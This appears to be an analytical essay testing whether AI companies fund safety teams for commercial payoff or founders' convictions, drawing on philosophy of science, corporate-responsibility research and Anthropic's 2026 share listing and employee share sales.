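Nobody has measured how much a safety team earns its company by helping it hire and keep staff or win the trust of officials and customers. Defenders of the commercial-demand explanation can therefore guess the size of the payoff after seeing what happened to the team. They can infer that the payoff was large if a company keeps a team that ships nothing, and small if the company closes it, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team. Either inference may be correct. But if the company's decision is the only evidence of what the team earned, no such decision can count against the explanation.

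### Two outcomes that teach nothing

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the charge exact:

> odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the theory is true ÷ chance of the evidence if its rival is true)

Suppose the theory is that companies fund safety teams for the indirect payoff, and the rival is that they fund them because their founders worry about AI. Under both, a team has a 0.6 chance of surviving the next three years and a 0.4 chance of closing. We multiply the odds between the two theories by 0.6 ÷ 0.6 if the team survives and by 0.4 ÷ 0.4 if it closes. Both ratios equal 1, so someone who began by thinking the theory 50% likely would still think so after watching a hundred teams.

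Defenders of the theory are mistaken if they count both survival and closure as evidence for it. Each outcome would have to be more likely under the theory than under its rival, which is impossible because the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1 under either theory.

The remedy is to estimate each team's payoff before the company decides whether to keep the team. Suppose half the teams have a high payoff and half a low one. Under the payoff theory, high-payoff teams have a 0.9 chance of surviving and low-payoff teams a 0.3 chance, so the average is still 0.6. Under the rival theory, both groups have a 0.6 chance, because worried founders don't check the payoff.

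| Payoff, estimated beforehand | What happens to the team | Chance under the payoff theory | Chance under the rival | Belief in the payoff theory, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Survives | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| High | Closes | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Low | Survives | 0.3 | 0.6 | 33% |
| Low | Closes | 0.7 | 0.4 | 64% |

The theory hasn't changed, but evidence could now show it to be wrong, provided the estimate is fairly accurate. If the estimate puts a third of the teams in the wrong category, the figures in the last column range only from 43% to 56%. Reaching any conclusion would then take many teams, but there are perhaps half a dozen companies to observe.

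### Popper, Lakatos and the extra assumption

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a scientific theory must rule something out. He knew that people can rescue almost any theory with an auxiliary hypothesis, an extra assumption that extends the theory to a case it did not cover. Philosophers call the rescue ad hoc when the assumption has no other use.

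The commercial-demand explanation is testable in its plain form, because it implies that a company that wants only to sell AI won't pay for years of research that can't improve a product. Companies do pay for such research, and the explanation fits that fact only if we also assume that the research benefits them indirectly. Popper accepted such added assumptions only if they made a theory easier to test. This one makes the theory harder to test, because anyone can assume the indirect benefit is as large as the facts require.

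Imre Lakatos, a younger colleague of Popper's, thought this was too harsh on working scientists, who rarely drop a good theory the first time a result contradicts it. In his account, a research programme has a hard core that its supporters refuse to give up and a belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust to protect it. They may adjust the belt as often as they like, as long as the changes predict new facts and some of those predictions come true.

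Astronomers have added assumptions to save a theory, with both good and bad results. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet must be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune close to Le Verrier's predicted position in 1846. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it doesn't exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the irregularity. Le Verrier's two assumptions were equally reasonable when he made them, because astronomers could test both by looking for the planet where he predicted it would be.

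The indirect-payoff explanation can meet Lakatos's first requirement because it predicts things few people would otherwise look for, such as engineers who never work on safety research accepting lower pay to work at a company that does it. It would meet his second requirement if somebody found that pay discount.

But having four channels makes the explanation hard to disprove. If engineers turn out to accept no pay cut, a defender can say that the payoff comes through retention, then through governments, then through customers. Suppose each channel independently has a 20% chance of producing favourable-looking evidence even if safety teams earn the company nothing. The chance that at least one of the four will look favourable is then 59%. Defenders therefore need to name the channel, and roughly how much they expect from it, before anyone looks at the evidence.

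### Motive, competition or side effect

The claim that companies have safety teams because the teams benefit them can mean three things. On the motive reading, managers fund the team because they expect the benefit. On the competition reading, managers may have other reasons, but companies with safety teams do better and crowd out those without. On the side-effect reading, the benefit is only a by-product of having the team.

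On the side-effect reading, the benefits don't explain why companies fund the research. Anthropic's name puts it near the top of alphabetical lists of AI companies, which may occasionally win it a customer. That benefit would explain the name only if the founders had chosen it for that reason, or if companies with names later in the alphabet tended to go out of business.

Social scientists call an explanation functional when it accounts for a practice by its useful effects. The philosopher Jon Elster (1984), in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, set conditions for a valid one. Put in terms of safety teams, they are:

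1. The payoff is an effect of the team.
2. The payoff benefits the company.
3. The people who set up the team did not intend the payoff.
4. The people who benefit do not recognise that the team causes it.
5. The payoff keeps the team in existence, through some feedback that runs through the company.

The side-effect reading satisfies at most the first four conditions. The motive reading fails the third, which is not a defect because it is an ordinary explanation based on managers' intentions. Supporting it requires evidence of what managers believed, whether or not they were right.

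The competition reading depends on the fifth condition, so its defenders have to describe the feedback. Companies would have to differ in their safety research for reasons unrelated to profit. Those that did more would have to earn more as a result and use the money to outgrow the others, until most of the industry consisted of companies with safety teams. This would have to happen faster than the companies' other differences changed.

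In the better case of the earlier worked example, a safety team makes a net profit of $30 million a year, about 0.04% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. If that profit raised the company's growth by 0.04 percentage points a year, Anthropic would take more than 1,500 years to double in size relative to an otherwise identical rival. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in one quarter, and competition can't select for such a small advantage in an industry this turbulent.

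There is also not much to drive out a company that spends too much on safety. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, although it has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Outside investors can't replace the managers either, because the founders and the trust hold the deciding votes.

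Elster's objection to Marxist writing about the state also applies to the usual reply that safety pays in the long run. When the state acted against the interests of capitalists, some Marxists said it was protecting their long-term interests, a method Elster summed up as "heads I win, tails you lose". He also objected on logical grounds that if a practice survives only because of its effects, early losses should end it before the later gains arrive. Only people who can plan will accept a loss now for a later gain. So anyone who says that a safety team loses money this year and will earn it back in 2032 can no longer use competition to explain why the team exists, and must show that managers planned it that way.

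William Jackson (2002), in *Functional explanation in economics*, defends a looser standard. He describes an intermediate case, in which people don't intend a benefit at first but later notice it and keep the practice because of it. This may be the most realistic account of AI companies. On this account, worried founders set up an alignment team, recruiters find that candidates like it, and the finance department spares it when money is short. The team would then have begun out of conviction and lasted because it helped with hiring. To test this, one would look at what managers say when they consider cutting a team, since what they said when they set it up would be evidence only of why it began.

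Jackson also discusses a standard difficulty with functional explanations, that something else might have done the job equally well. A company that wants officials to listen can hire people who used to work at the Pentagon, and one that wants customers' trust can promise to compensate them for damage. Even if a company really needed goodwill, that would not explain why it chose alignment theory as the way to get it.

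### Predictions that could fail

The motive reading can be tested if its defenders commit to predictions in advance. It also has to do better than three rival explanations. The first is that the founders who control the companies want the research for its own sake. The second is that philanthropic donors paid for the early research and for training researchers, whom the companies then hired. The third is that more powerful models give researchers more to study and more to worry about, regardless of the effect on sales.

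| Prediction of the payoff theory | What would refute it | What the rivals predict | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams grow when AI researchers are scarce | Researchers' pay soars while safety's share of staff and compute stays level or falls | Convictions: teams grow when leaders become more worried. Philanthropy: when grants have trained more people. Capability: when new models behave in new ways | No company has published figures over several years. OpenAI closed three groups between 2024 and 2026, while competing fiercely for staff |
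| Companies favour work that outsiders can see | A company goes on paying for research that it never publishes or mentions | Convictions: secret work does as well as public work. Philanthropy: visible work, because donors can judge it. Capability: work on the newest models | Unclear. Anthropic postponed some long-range projects, perhaps for good reasons |
| Engineers outside the team accept less pay because of it | Engineers with several offers show no discount | Convictions: any discount is for the mission and would survive the team's closure. Philanthropy: no discount outside the team. Capability: pay depends on models and chips | Biologists and clerks have accepted less in loosely similar cases. No AI company has released its offers |
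| Closures follow a fall in the team's indirect value | A company closes a team that recruits, staff, officials and customers value as much as ever | Convictions: closures follow changes or quarrels among leaders. Philanthropy: they follow growth in outside funding. Capability: they follow a shift in what new models make urgent | Superalignment closed after disputes over priorities and chips. Nobody had measured its value |
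| Internal documents name the payoff | Budget papers justify the team without mentioning recruits, staff, officials or customers | Convictions: the papers discuss danger. Philanthropy: they discuss what outsiders already fund. Capability: they discuss what new models do | OpenAI's founders linked openness to hiring in 2016. No similar document about a safety team has come out |

A preference for visible work is a weak test of the payoff theory. The philanthropic funding theory predicts the same preference, because researchers trained on grants want to publish anyway. Growth in a tight labour market is a better test, but record pay, much stronger models and more alarm about AI arrived together in 2025 and 2026. Growth in a company's safety team during those years would therefore be consistent with nearly every theory in the table.

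Pay is the most promising test, because it concerns people whose behaviour the founders' convictions don't directly determine. Separating the team's appeal from the mission's would still require a change in the team, such as a closure or a large cut.

Internal documents can refute the payoff theory much better than they can confirm it. Friedman complained that companies present profit-seeking as virtue, but employees who believe in safety research have reason to do the reverse when they ask for funding. An alignment researcher who wants ten more colleagues may tell the finance department that they will help with recruitment, whatever her real reason. A budget paper that mentions the payoff is therefore weak evidence of motive. A long series of budget papers that never mentioned it would be strong evidence against the theory, since nobody has to hide a commercial reason from the finance department.

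Anthropic's prospectus is a poor substitute for such papers, because lawyers wrote it for the public. It uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The founders' letter calls Anthropic a "deeply values-driven organization", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This language doesn't show whether the founders have convictions, because founders without any would also write it if they had built a brand on safety.

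The prospectus is more useful where it describes indirect harms to the company. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article that draws on Politico, Anthropic warns that its public positions on safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government procurement, and could affect visa decisions about its employees. If a company lost foreign researchers this way, its safety positions would hurt hiring, which they are supposed to help. Anthropic may overstate these risks to protect itself from lawsuits. But any honest test of the theory has to allow for a negative effect on the company, which the theory as usually stated does not.

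### Rich companies can afford good works

Management researchers have argued for half a century about the broader question of whether social responsibility raises profits. They have had thousands of companies to study, so comparing the far smaller number of AI companies may not settle the narrower question about safety research.

In *The Corporate Social Performance–Financial Performance Link* (1997), Sandra Waddock and Samuel Graves compared the social ratings of 469 large American companies with their financial results before and after. Companies with better ratings did better financially afterwards, as believers in a payoff expect. But companies that had done well financially also had better ratings afterwards, which they attributed to slack resources, meaning that a company with money to spare can afford good works. Waddock and Graves thought both effects were real and might reinforce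 each other.

Measuring generosity before profit doesn't show that one caused the other, because profitable companies tend to stay profitable. A company that did well last year and gives generously this year would probably do well next year even without giving.

Marc Orlitzky, Frank Schmidt and Sara Rynes combined the results of 52 studies in *Corporate Social and Financial Performance* (2003). The average correlation between social and financial performance was 0.18, and it rose to 0.36 when they corrected for sampling and measurement error. Even at 0.36, differences in social performance account for only about 13% of the variation in financial performance. They also concluded that causation ran in both directions.

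In *Misery Loves Companies*, published the same year, Joshua Margolis and James Walsh counted results from 127 studies. Of the 109 that tried to predict financial performance from social performance, 54 found a positive relationship, seven a negative one, 28 none and 20 a mixture. Of the 22 that tried to predict social performance from financial performance, 16 found a positive relationship. Studies testing whether financial success leads to social performance therefore found support more often than those testing the reverse. Margolis and Walsh doubted the quality of much of this research, so the tally is only suggestive. They also thought the search for a payoff had distracted scholars from asking what companies ought to do about human misery if helping doesn't pay.

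Reverse causation could easily mislead someone comparing AI companies. Suppose ten companies each spend 1% of revenue on safety research and earn nothing from it. The company with $50 billion in revenue spends $500 million, and the one with $1 billion spends $10 million. A chart of safety spending against revenue would show a straight line, even though the research earned nothing. Dividing spending by revenue would remove this pattern, but it would return if companies treated safety research as a luxury and spent a larger share on it as they grew richer.

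Anthropic's history is consistent with safety research increasing sales, but also with sales funding more safety research. In 2023 the company could not have paid for a $300 million safety team out of its revenue, and now it can. A rise in both safety research and sales doesn't show which caused the other, and better models may be causing both.

A sudden change in a company's wealth would help test the explanations, if nothing else changed. Anthropic's listing raised $107.3 billion, including a private placement, but the company already had more cash than that, so it might not spend more on safety research even if it treated it as a luxury. A slump would be a better test. When money runs short, companies should cut safety research first if it is a luxury, but keep it for as long as it pays for itself. Founders who believe in the research would keep it too, so a slump could show whether companies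 fund it only because they can afford to, but couldn't distinguish between the other two explanations.

### What a share price can show

Anthropic has had a daily share price since it listed on 19 November 2026, so economists can study how that price moves when news about safety comes out.

The method is called an event study. It subtracts the part of a share's movement that the rest of the market explains:

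> abnormal return = Anthropic's return − (β × the market's return)

Here β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market. This subtraction makes a large difference on the second day of trading. On the morning of the Pentagon's latest warning, Anthropic's shares were down by as much as 10% and Nasdaq 100 futures by 1.8%, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. If β is 2, which is a guess because the shares had traded for only one day, the market accounts for 3.6 percentage points of the fall and leaves 6.4 unexplained. But SpaceX, another large new listing and the owner of xAI, was down by more than 5%, and subtracting its fall instead leaves less than 5 points unexplained.

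Investors also feared that employees would sell. Only about 6% of the company trades freely, Gulf News reports, so fairly small sales can move the price a lot, as can large purchases. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds will buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year, regardless of what Anthropic does about safety.

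Even in calmer months, no one could tell from the share price whether an alignment team pays for itself. Suppose investors value the example's $30 million of yearly profit at 30 times earnings, or $900 million. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offering price, counting all potential shares, so closing the team should lower the share price by 0.06%. If the shares move by 4% on a typical day for other reasons, an economist would need about 18,000 such closures to detect the effect, and Anthropic can provide at most one.

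Share prices are better suited to testing expensive decisions, such as holding back a finished model. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School says in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that the stock price will react if safety decisions hurt Anthropic's finances, and that investors will then have reason to pressure the company. If investors believed that caution earned enough trust to pay for itself, the price should hold steady or rise when Anthropic announces a delay. If the price falls every time and the founders keep delaying models, conviction better explains their decisions.

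A defender of the payoff theory could answer that investors are short-sighted and that the trust will pay later. Elster complained about this kind of juggling with time, and fixing the period beforehand prevents it. Someone who thinks a delay will pay for itself within two years should say so when the company announces the delay, and accept the result.

Such delays may be rare. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, point out that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published his essay on pacing AI. The company did restrict its Mythos model in April. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the founders and the trust that elects most of the board had agreed on that delay, but that they felt they were ahead of their rivals at the time. A company in the lead loses little by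 delaying. If Anthropic delayed a model while it was behind, that would be far stronger evidence of conviction, and investors' reaction would show roughly how much they thought the delay cost.

Accidents at other companies provide another test. If customers reward a reputation for safety, Anthropic's shares should rise relative to those of other AI companies when an OpenAI model does something dangerous. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic too, Boston 25 News reports. A fall after OpenAI's accident would therefore show only that investors expected regulation to hurt Anthropic more than any new customers would help it. A rise would be more informative because it would have happened despite the fear of regulation, though investors might just expect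 OpenAI to be distracted for the next few months.

### When employees become free to sell

The listing also raises the financial cost to employees of supporting safety. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. The typical employee has much less, because about half the staff arrived within the past nine months. Still, an engineer with $10 million in shares who supports a delay that lowers the price by 5% is giving up $500,000, at least on paper. Before the listing, signing an open letter cost very little. If employees with large holdings keep calling for caution when they can see what it does to their savings, they value safety enough to give up money for it, and if they go quiet, they supported it only while doing so cost them little.

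Anthropic employees could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first results as a public company, early in 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most of them must fix the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. Sales soon after an accident will therefore be weak evidence of what employees thought of it, because they will have arranged most of those sales beforehand.

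People who stayed mainly for the money should begin to leave once they have some of it. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists former employees alongside current ones among those who can sell in the first stage, so nobody has to stay at the company just to sell shares they already own. The shares they haven't yet earned are the financial reason to stay. Selling weakens that reason, because somebody with $5 million in the bank can afford to give up next year's shares.

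Outsiders would notice only a large rise in departures. At the rate implied by SignalFire's 80% retention figure, a company of 5,300 people loses about 560 a year, or 47 a month. Chance alone will often move the monthly number by seven in either direction. A jump to 80 in the month after the first results would be clear evidence that money had been keeping people from leaving. The safety team in the worked example prevents 30 departures a year, or two or three a month, which is too few for any outsider to notice.

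Earlier share sales will also make the result harder to interpret, because some of the early employees who wanted to leave once they had money have presumably left already. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that in 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million per person. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026) reports that the company had arranged billions of dollars of such sales in total.

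That buyback is a natural experiment, one that no researcher had to set up. Staff with 25 months at the company could take the money and staff with 23 months could not, but the two groups were otherwise much alike. If more of the first group left over the next year, the cash made them more likely to leave. Few people had joined the company in early 2023, so the comparison would be small, but firms that track careers could make it now.

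Comparing current employees could separate those who believe in the mission from everyone else. According to thezvi, Anthropic has a special class of shares that gives employees votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. A pledge costs money, so it is better evidence of someone's values than a survey answer. If employees who made large pledges stay after the listing and those who made none leave, people are staying for the mission after the financial reason to stay has gone. Only Anthropic could make this comparison properly, and it would have to allow for how long each person had worked there.

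The same pledges will make the rival explanations harder to separate. If employees give away even 1% of their holdings, charities will receive about $2.3 billion, and some of it will probably pay for safety research. Philanthropic money would then grow because an AI company had succeeded commercially.

None of these departures would show how the safety team affects retention, because the listing made employees richer but didn't change the team. The listing does allow a different test of the payoff theory. An engineer who is waiting to sell her shares may put up with a decision she dislikes. Once she has the money, she can more easily resign if the company cuts a safety team she cares about. So if managers fund such teams to keep their staff, as the payoff theory holds, they should protect them more carefully as employees become free to sell during 2027. If the founders' convictions explain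 the funding instead, the teams should fare the same before and after.

OpenAI may provide a second chance to test the explanation. It has already closed its best-known safety team, and it has delayed its plans to go public but is reportedly considering a listing in 2027. If its employees leave at the same rate as Anthropic's once they can sell their shares, the companies' different records on safety research made little difference to who stayed. If many more of them leave, the research could be one reason, but so could any other difference between the two companies.
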